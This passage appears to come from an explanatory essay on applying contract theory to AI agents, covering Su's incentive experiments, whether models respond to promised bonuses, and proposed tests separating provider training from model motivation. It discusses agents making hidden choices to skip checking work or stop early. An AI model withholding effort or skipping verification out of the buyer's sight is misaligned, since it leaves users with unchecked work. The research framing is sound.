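Without the permissions, the agent could not complete some of the tasks at all, so the second figure does not show that it worked less hard. An elasticity defined on the principal's return combines the effect of motivating an agent with the effect of equipping it. By that measure, even a machine with no interests of its own would have a high elasticity with respect to its power supply. To isolate the response to incentives, a buyer would have to hold the agent's resources fixed and measure how its hidden choices, such as how often it runs the tests before delivering code, change with the payment.

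The simulated agent also responds to incentives because Su programmed it to choose the effort with the highest payoff. The simulation can therefore show how the measure works, but not whether real agents respond to incentives this way.

Su ran a separate test on two real models, with 60 tasks in each of four conditions. When the model was told that its bonus and continued employment depended on success, it succeeded on 52 tasks instead of 54 (86.7% versus 90.0%, p = 0.62). The test could easily have missed a moderate effect, because scores on three of the four kinds of task were at or near perfect and only the 15 scheduling tasks left much room for improvement. Giving the more valuable tasks to a stronger model with a larger budget, and allowing every task a check and a second attempt, raised success to 100% at 4.8 times the cost, which again shows the value of resources. Su didn't pay any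 model or test a live product, and nobody has yet estimated the elasticity for a real agent.

### Money-seeking agents or trained habits?

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen assume that an AI agent seeks profit, as its provider does, and they expect this assumption to become more accurate as AI improves. But they concede that it is unclear how much an agent responds to incentives, and that this depends on how developers train it.

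The experiments fit that concession better than the assumption. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable understood the same payoffs but behaved very differently, and seven models with consistent preferences did not write better for outcomes they preferred. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that showing coherent preferences in a choice test is not evidence that those preferences motivate a model elsewhere. Training is the obvious explanation for the differences between models, but none of these studies varied it to check.

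Both positions can be right, but about different parties. A provider might train its coding agent to stop early because computation is expensive. Offering the coding agent a bonus in the prompt would then change nothing, but offering the provider a bonus might lead it to change the default settings or train the next version differently. In that case the buyer should treat the provider as the agent in the theory and the coding agent's behavior as one of the provider's hidden choices, even if the provider takes months to adjust.

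An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning similar jobs to a flat fee or to payment for results. Certified hardware would record which model ran, how many tokens it used and whether it checked its work. In one group of jobs, the provider could adjust its system to the contract. In another, the system would stay fixed, and only a truthful description of the payment in the prompt would vary. If payment for results raised effort only in the first group, the provider would be responding. If it also raised effort in the second, the model would be responding too, provided that a plain appeal for effort of similar length did not have the same effect. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of jobs where the agent checks its work would take about 385 jobs under each form of payment.

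A developer could test the role of training more directly by training two copies of a model, one with a penalty for computation and one without, and then varying the reward promised in the prompt. If the penalty changed how much checking the copies did but the promised reward did not, their effort would depend more on training than on the reward. If both copies worked harder for larger rewards, even on tasks where the reward did not change the right answer, the case for modelling the agent itself as seeking money would be much stronger.
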